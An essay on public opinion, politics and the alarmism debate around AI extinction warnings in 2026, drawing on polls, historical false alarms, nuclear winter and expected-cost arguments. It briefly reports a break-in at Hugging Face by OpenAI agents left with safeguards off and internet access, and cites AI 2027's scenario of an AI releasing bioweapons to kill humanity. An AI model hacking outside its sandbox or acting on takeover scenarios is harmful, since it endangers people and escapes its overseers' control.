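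Public opinion on AI risk shows signs of the partisan split seen over climate change. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a smaller gap in Politico's poll, where 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The parties may agree that a danger exists but differ on how much it matters. Trump was meanwhile telling his supporters not to worry, and said "No, I don't have any" when asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction.

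### Worry, priorities and votes

None of these figures shows how people rank AI against other problems. Gallup's March 2026 poll, in which health care came top, cannot show this either, because AI was not among the 16 national worries it measured. The poll also predates the break-in. SmarterArticles takes AI's absence from the poll as a sign that few people consider it a high priority. A better sign is the small size of a London march in February 2026, which drew about 300 people and which organisers called the largest protest ever held about AI safety.

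Staff at The Argument, an American magazine that runs its own polls, discussed what might make AI a more salient issue. One of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take "a crisis". The staff compared AI to abortion, since an opinion can show up in polls for years without affecting an election and then suddenly matter. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but nobody could see how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022.

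The midterm elections took place on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's post. People worried about AI could vote on that worry only where the candidates disagreed about it. A Trump voter in Ohio who thinks there is a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity might have to abandon her party on immigration, taxes and abortion to vote on a danger that her president dismisses. The autumn's polls on extinction cannot show how many people did so, and it would be a mistake to treat the 63 per cent as a bloc of voters.

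Support for particular policies also depends on the choices offered. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it. Independent safety standards were far more popular, with 86 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll supporting them even if they slowed development. Downs would expect some of that support to fade when people learn what they lose from the delay.

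### What governments did, and why

Official action after the summer was considerable, but little of it clearly began with Coxon.

- On 3 September, five days before he resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development. They formally unveiled it on 23 September.
- In mid-September Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).
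- Later in the autumn the UN panel published its brief on the break-in, and the governments and companies behind the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents.
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

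The lawsuit and the UN brief owe more to the break-in than to Coxon. A state can sue a company over an attack on another company's computers, but not because a rival's former employee is frightened. The Sanders bill came too early for Coxon to have caused it, and it resembles the ban the Future of Life Institute had called for almost a year earlier. Safety testing and incident reports were also old proposals. Kingdon would have expected officials to turn to existing proposals like these.

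Coxon's warning probably had more effect on the press and the companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberately slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. The essay may have been in preparation for weeks, but the others would have found it harder to ignore in a week when their own staff were on the front pages. The self-regulation agreement that Trump gathered executives to sign that month is hard to attribute to either the incident or the warning. Trump had no fear of extinction, though by then he had both a public incident and a public quarrel to deal with.

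The break-in and the warning also depended on each other. In August most people had not heard of the break-in, and for years the warnings had sounded like science fiction. The break-in gave officials something to investigate, and Coxon gave broadcasters a reason to talk about it. Worry had been rising since 2024, before either of them, so some of the political interest might have come anyway.

Officials also tend to respond to an incident by addressing the specific problem it exposed. The break-in exposed weak security, and people who doubt that AI could cause extinction can still support better security. But better security does not solve the problem Hubinger described, which is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Relying on incidents to prompt action is even riskier in biology. The laboratory accidents of 2014 harmed nobody, but the first undisputed release of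 an engineered virus might cause a pandemic.

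## The charge of alarmism and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 also drew critics. Within a month, writers on the left and the right had called the fear of extinction a false prophecy or a sales pitch. Opponents of climate policy had already made most of these arguments, and some of the arguments are much better than others.

### Doomsdays that never came

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, published ten days after Coxon's post, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) listed eminent people who had been certain of disaster. Around the end of the Second World War, H. G. Wells declared that the end of all life was close and unavoidable. In 1979, ten years before the Berlin Wall came down, Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could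 prevent it.

Critics also cite the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He soon added that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares that line with Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. NeuroLogica Blog's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) attributes the failure of the famine forecast largely to the green revolution, a dramatic rise in farm yields.

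The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) quotes Coxon alongside Ehrlich and Greta Thunberg. Thunberg said in 2018, passing on an article about a scientist's views, that climate change will "wipe out humanity" unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years. The five years were a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for extinction, but critics read her statement as giving a date for the end of the world. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) lists her statement with the Mayan calendar.

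Some entries on these lists are not clear failures. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because COVID-19 killed only 7 million. But that is the official count, and WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone. The pundit was at least right that the next pandemic would be terrible.

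If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the lack of correct predictions so far is weaker evidence against extinction than it seems. This doesn't excuse Morgenthau or Ehrlich, since many people would have survived a world war or a famine and could have confirmed that they were right.

The record is also more informative about old dangers than new ones. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* contrasts natural dangers, which experts believe are very unlikely to destroy humanity in any one century, with nuclear weapons, which have come extremely close to causing a catastrophe. Humans have survived for at least 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of wiping them out in each century, the odds of lasting this long would be about one in 500 million, so the natural risk must be much lower than that. Nuclear weapons have existed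 for only about eight decades. Even if the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war were 10 per cent in every decade, people would have had a 43 per cent chance of avoiding one so far. There is almost no record yet for AI that can act on its own.

Some predictions fail because people act on them. In 1974 chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Mueller himself quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial that says society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and society is unlikely to decide that without a warning. Ehrlich can't claim this defence, because Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when his book came out.

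Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which makes fun of the demand for "techno-apocalypses", grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately. The history of such predictions is a good reason to distrust anyone certain of doom, particularly by a given date, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

Mueller complains that today's alarmists have protected themselves by giving probabilities. If everyone is still alive in ten years, he jokes, those who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction will announce that they were 90 per cent right. Suppose one forecaster says 10 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten years of survival, the observer should favour the second forecaster by only 53 to 47. Survival would therefore be weak evidence about which forecast was better,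 which is a problem for sceptics as well as alarmists.

Predictions about the steps towards a disaster are easier to check. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) pointed out in November that *AI 2027* had called 2027 the most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away. In the scenario, however, the machines don't kill everyone until 2030, and its writers' median dates were somewhat later. An uneventful 2027 would be evidence against the timetable, but it wouldn't show whether the disaster will eventually happen.

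### What false alarms cost

People who hear too many false alarms may ignore a real one. Tornado warnings are a good test, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published a study of more than 20,000 American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. But forecasters could not save lives just by warning less often, because people would also get less notice of real tornadoes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

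A 2019 study by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, based on surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, casts some doubt on the explanation. People's beliefs about the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate in their county, and the real rate did not predict whether they took shelter. Simmons and Sutter measured the more important outcome, casualties, but they had to infer that distrust was the cause.

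A family in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year and learns within an hour whether each one was right. People get no such feedback on warnings of extinction, but they do notice when a predicted deadline passes. The ecologist Guy McPherson predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. The writer Andrew Doyle, who does not want people to dismiss the fears about AI, worries that forecasts like this have left them too jaded to listen.

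Weak statistics can do similar damage. In 2023 the campaigner Tristan Harris publicised the claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, the figure came from one survey question, which about 150 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered. Katja Grace and colleagues' much larger survey later that year produced a similar result, so Harris may have been roughly right, but at the time he had too little evidence to say what researchers in general believed.

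A false alarm can do the most harm when people act on it. Ehrlich and the writers William and Paul Paddock thought India was beyond saving. According to First Things' *Ehrlich Still Hysterical After All These Years*, Monkombu Swaminathan, the scientist who introduced the new crops there, said that following their advice could have led to tens of millions of deaths.

Nobody has proposed anything so drastic about AI, but some critics fear bad laws. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that AI is a tool with different uses in different industries, and that existing law, with some changes, can handle it. He thinks it significant that President Trump and Lina Khan, a combative regulator under President Biden, both take this view. But Khan also wrote that governments should pursue new efforts alongside the old laws, so her support for his argument is doubtful. Existing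 law works well against fraud and faulty products because a court can punish the company afterwards, but it offers much less protection against catastrophe, for the reason the UN panel gave about the limits of liability.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the fullest example of a scientific warning that critics called alarmist and nobody could safely test. Schoch-Spana and colleagues trace the idea to a 1980 argument by Luis Alvarez and colleagues that an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sun. The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks then suggested that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could also affect the climate. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan combined dust and smoke in a computer model and found that a nuclear war could cool the Earth by 15 degrees Celsius or more, bringing darkness and famine.

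The work was politically unwelcome before the public had heard of it. The night before a scientific conference in 1982, a NASA administrator called one researcher and told him not to present his findings, for fear of a backlash from senior Reagan officials. NASA also threatened to withdraw funding from Toon, Ackerman and Pollack.

In October 1983 Sagan announced the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The scientific paper appeared in *Science* two months later. About a hundred scientists had privately examined and discussed the work that spring, but millions of readers learned the conclusion before most scientists could study the method. Some colleagues quietly accused Sagan of "cherry picking" the most extreme results.

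The model was crude because it treated the planet as dry land, without oceans to keep it warm or winds to spread the smoke unevenly. Stephen Schneider, who later described the scientist's "double ethical bind", worked with Starley Thompson on a model that included both. They concluded that the result would be closer to a "nuclear autumn", serious but less catastrophic. Large studies by the US National Academy of Sciences and an international committee followed, and by the later 1980s more scientists accepted the basic theory, though not the most extreme figures.

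Sagan hurt his credibility in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough, and he later admitted the mistake. The science of nuclear winter is still unsettled. Toon and the meteorologist Alan Robock have calculated that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause famine around the world, while a team at Los Alamos reported in 2018 that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

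Mikhail Gorbachev praised the nuclear winter theory in 1988, after he and Reagan had signed their treaty to eliminate medium-range missiles, so his praise doesn't show that the publicity worked. Sagan was probably right that a large nuclear war would cool the planet, but he was too confident about how much. Waiting two months for *Science* to publish the findings would have done the disarmament movement almost no harm and deprived his critics of an easy complaint. It would not have satisfied the Reagan administration, which disliked the conclusion itself.

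### Who gains from the warning

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He says technology companies have drawn on old tales about intelligent machines to present their staff as geniuses whose work is dangerous because it is so brilliant. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) calls apocalyptic talk a proven way to build "market hype" and influence regulation.

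This theory does not fit many of the people giving the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. Doyle also mentions Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic. Sharma resigned in February 2026, saying that "the world is in peril" and that he would study poetry. Former employees may still own shares, so resigning doesn't remove every financial interest. But Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly as a professor, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the companies to stop.

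The warnings are also a strange way to sell a product, because they could invite regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, told the BBC that anyone who ignored experts giving such warnings would be a "moron". *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, an article in Current Affairs, uses the companies' fears against them in its title. The warnings could still help companies raise money, because they may suggest to investors that the technology is powerful.

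Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical, and in September he had accepted that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere (*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the insiders mean what they say, but doesn't see why anyone else should believe them. He writes that nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, which grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing. If he is right, a hundred worried researchers may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. The point does not apply to Hinton and Bengio, who came to these fears after decades of ordinary research on neural networks.

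Price and Connelly (2023) argue in *Nature and the Machines* that officials should ignore attacks on motives unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The engineers' own managers then overruled them, and seven people died. But the engineers had helped design the seals and had data on them. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a superintelligent machine, so it is reasonable to ask more about the source of a warning about one.

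Ball's question about how Hubinger arrived at 10 per cent is therefore fair. Hinton called that figure reasonable, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The highest guess Axios collected was 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

### Real dangers and a doubtful date

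Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, accepts more of the warning than most opponents do. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against false stories about his career and considers him a good witness to what people inside the companies believe. Marcus agrees that AI carries many real risks but rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030.

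His main objection is that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every human being. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation. In a passage of *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. The passage describes a way it could happen but offers no evidence that it would.

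When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball was unimpressed and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left its agents a route to the internet. The incident shows that AI agents can do serious damage when a company is careless, but it falls far short of showing that they could exterminate humanity.

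Marcus has a strong case against extinction by a particular year, but a weaker one against catastrophe, because an engineered virus would not need to reach every island and submarine to kill a tenth of humanity. He and Coxon may also disagree less than his title suggests. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Marcus denies that it is going to, so someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent could agree with both.

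Marcus also claims that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" whenever they hear it. The companies did grow rich over that decade, but their hundreds of millions of users are a simpler explanation for the investment. As for whether doom talk crowds out other risks, the Zurich experiments found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms.

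### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Two people can agree that extinction is unlikely and still disagree about what to do. Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre, proposes a rule for such cases in *Big bang, low bar*: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Hospitals already accept false alarms to avoid missing real emergencies. In an example Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because sending home someone who is having a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts worry more about the opposite error and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

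One way to make the rule precise is to compare expected costs. Suppose that a precaution costs *C*, that a disaster would cost *L*, and that the probability of the disaster is *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If the precaution is certain to prevent the disaster, it is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p > C / L*

If the precaution removes only a fraction *r* of the risk, the condition becomes *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

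A crude calculation could value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million and ignore future generations. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion. Two measures can be compared using invented costs: $80 billion for compulsory safety testing, and $8 trillion in lost growth and delayed medicines for a long slowdown in AI research.

| Measure | Worth it above this probability, if it always works | If it removes a tenth of the risk |
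|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Long slowdown | 0.1% | 1% |

On these numbers, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38 per cent) and the median AI specialist (3 per cent) should both support testing, even if it removes only a tenth of the risk. If a slowdown also removes only a tenth, only the specialist should support it. A slowdown might even increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful country take the lead, in which case no probability would justify it.

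Price wants people to take the risk seriously and does not argue for a particular policy. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he estimates at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. The comparison is loose, because airlines learned from millions of flights and many crashes, while humanity might not get a second attempt at superintelligence.

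### Would any invented catastrophe pass?

An obvious weakness of the formula is that a large enough *L* can justify almost any precaution. Suppose a stranger in the street threatens to destroy a trillion inhabited worlds unless you give him your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but with so many lives at stake, even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth seems to favour handing it over. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

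Price answers that people have to rely on experts to tell serious risks from invented ones, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This answer is not quite enough, because many of those experts are the people raising the alarm, and Hinton admits that the numbers are guesses. The sceptics' estimates make a better reply. In the eight-week study of the disagreement, the sceptical group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, or about one in 800. That is also a guess, but it comes from sceptics who were free to give a number as low as one in a billion.

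*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* sets stricter conditions for letting large numbers sway anyone: a defensible minimum for the probability, a maximum for the harm, and a search for other possibilities that are just as likely and just as bad. The stranger fails the first condition because nothing supports any minimum probability for his threat. He also fails the last, since another stranger might destroy the same worlds if you did pay. Tests and incidents give the case about AI some support, but not enough to set a minimum probability of extinction. The case meets the second condition only if campaigners limit the harm to a definite number of lives. Those who add trillions of possible future people come closer to the stranger's reasoning.

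People who dismiss a risk also need to allow for their own mistakes. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is wrong. If the chance of disaster would be 1 per cent in that case, the possibility of a mistake adds one in 100,000 to the risk, ten times the original estimate. A claim that a probability is very low therefore needs a very reliable argument. Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who thinks a risk can be ignored because it is unlikely, but it can't be used to estimate the probability or to judge whether a proposed remedy would work.

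### Is AI dividing the parties?

Many Americans may never weigh these arguments, because they take their view from their party. This happened with climate change, and polls suggest it has begun to happen with AI. In YouGov's surveys, fear that AI will end the human race has grown sharply among liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives.

The steady conservative figure is not reassuring, because the gap over climate change opened in much the same way. Most of the division that Gallup recorded between 1997 and 2008 came from Democrats becoming more convinced rather than from Republicans changing their minds.

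Some conservative commentators already treat warnings about AI and climate change as one subject. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* remarks that the new prophets of doom appeared just as "the bottom fell out of the market for climate alarmism". Marcus saw people who appeared to be on the right calling Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. But conservatives do not all agree. The Daily Wire's *only a few people win from ai hysteria everyone else loses* attacks the panic and notes that Fox News interviewed Coxon.

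The parties are still less divided over AI than over climate change. They were 24 points apart in September 2026 on whether the risks of AI are very serious, and 47 points apart in early 2024 on whether climate change should be a top priority. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Conservatives in the dial tests also supported particular safety rules, and Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

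Who speaks for a cause affects how people receive it, as the Clinton White House's climate campaign showed. The best-known proposals in Congress after the summer of 2026 came from Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, and from two Democrats, Greg Casar and Chris Van Hollen, while Trump dismissed the danger. A Republican who knows nothing else about the subject could easily conclude that worrying about AI is a Democratic position.
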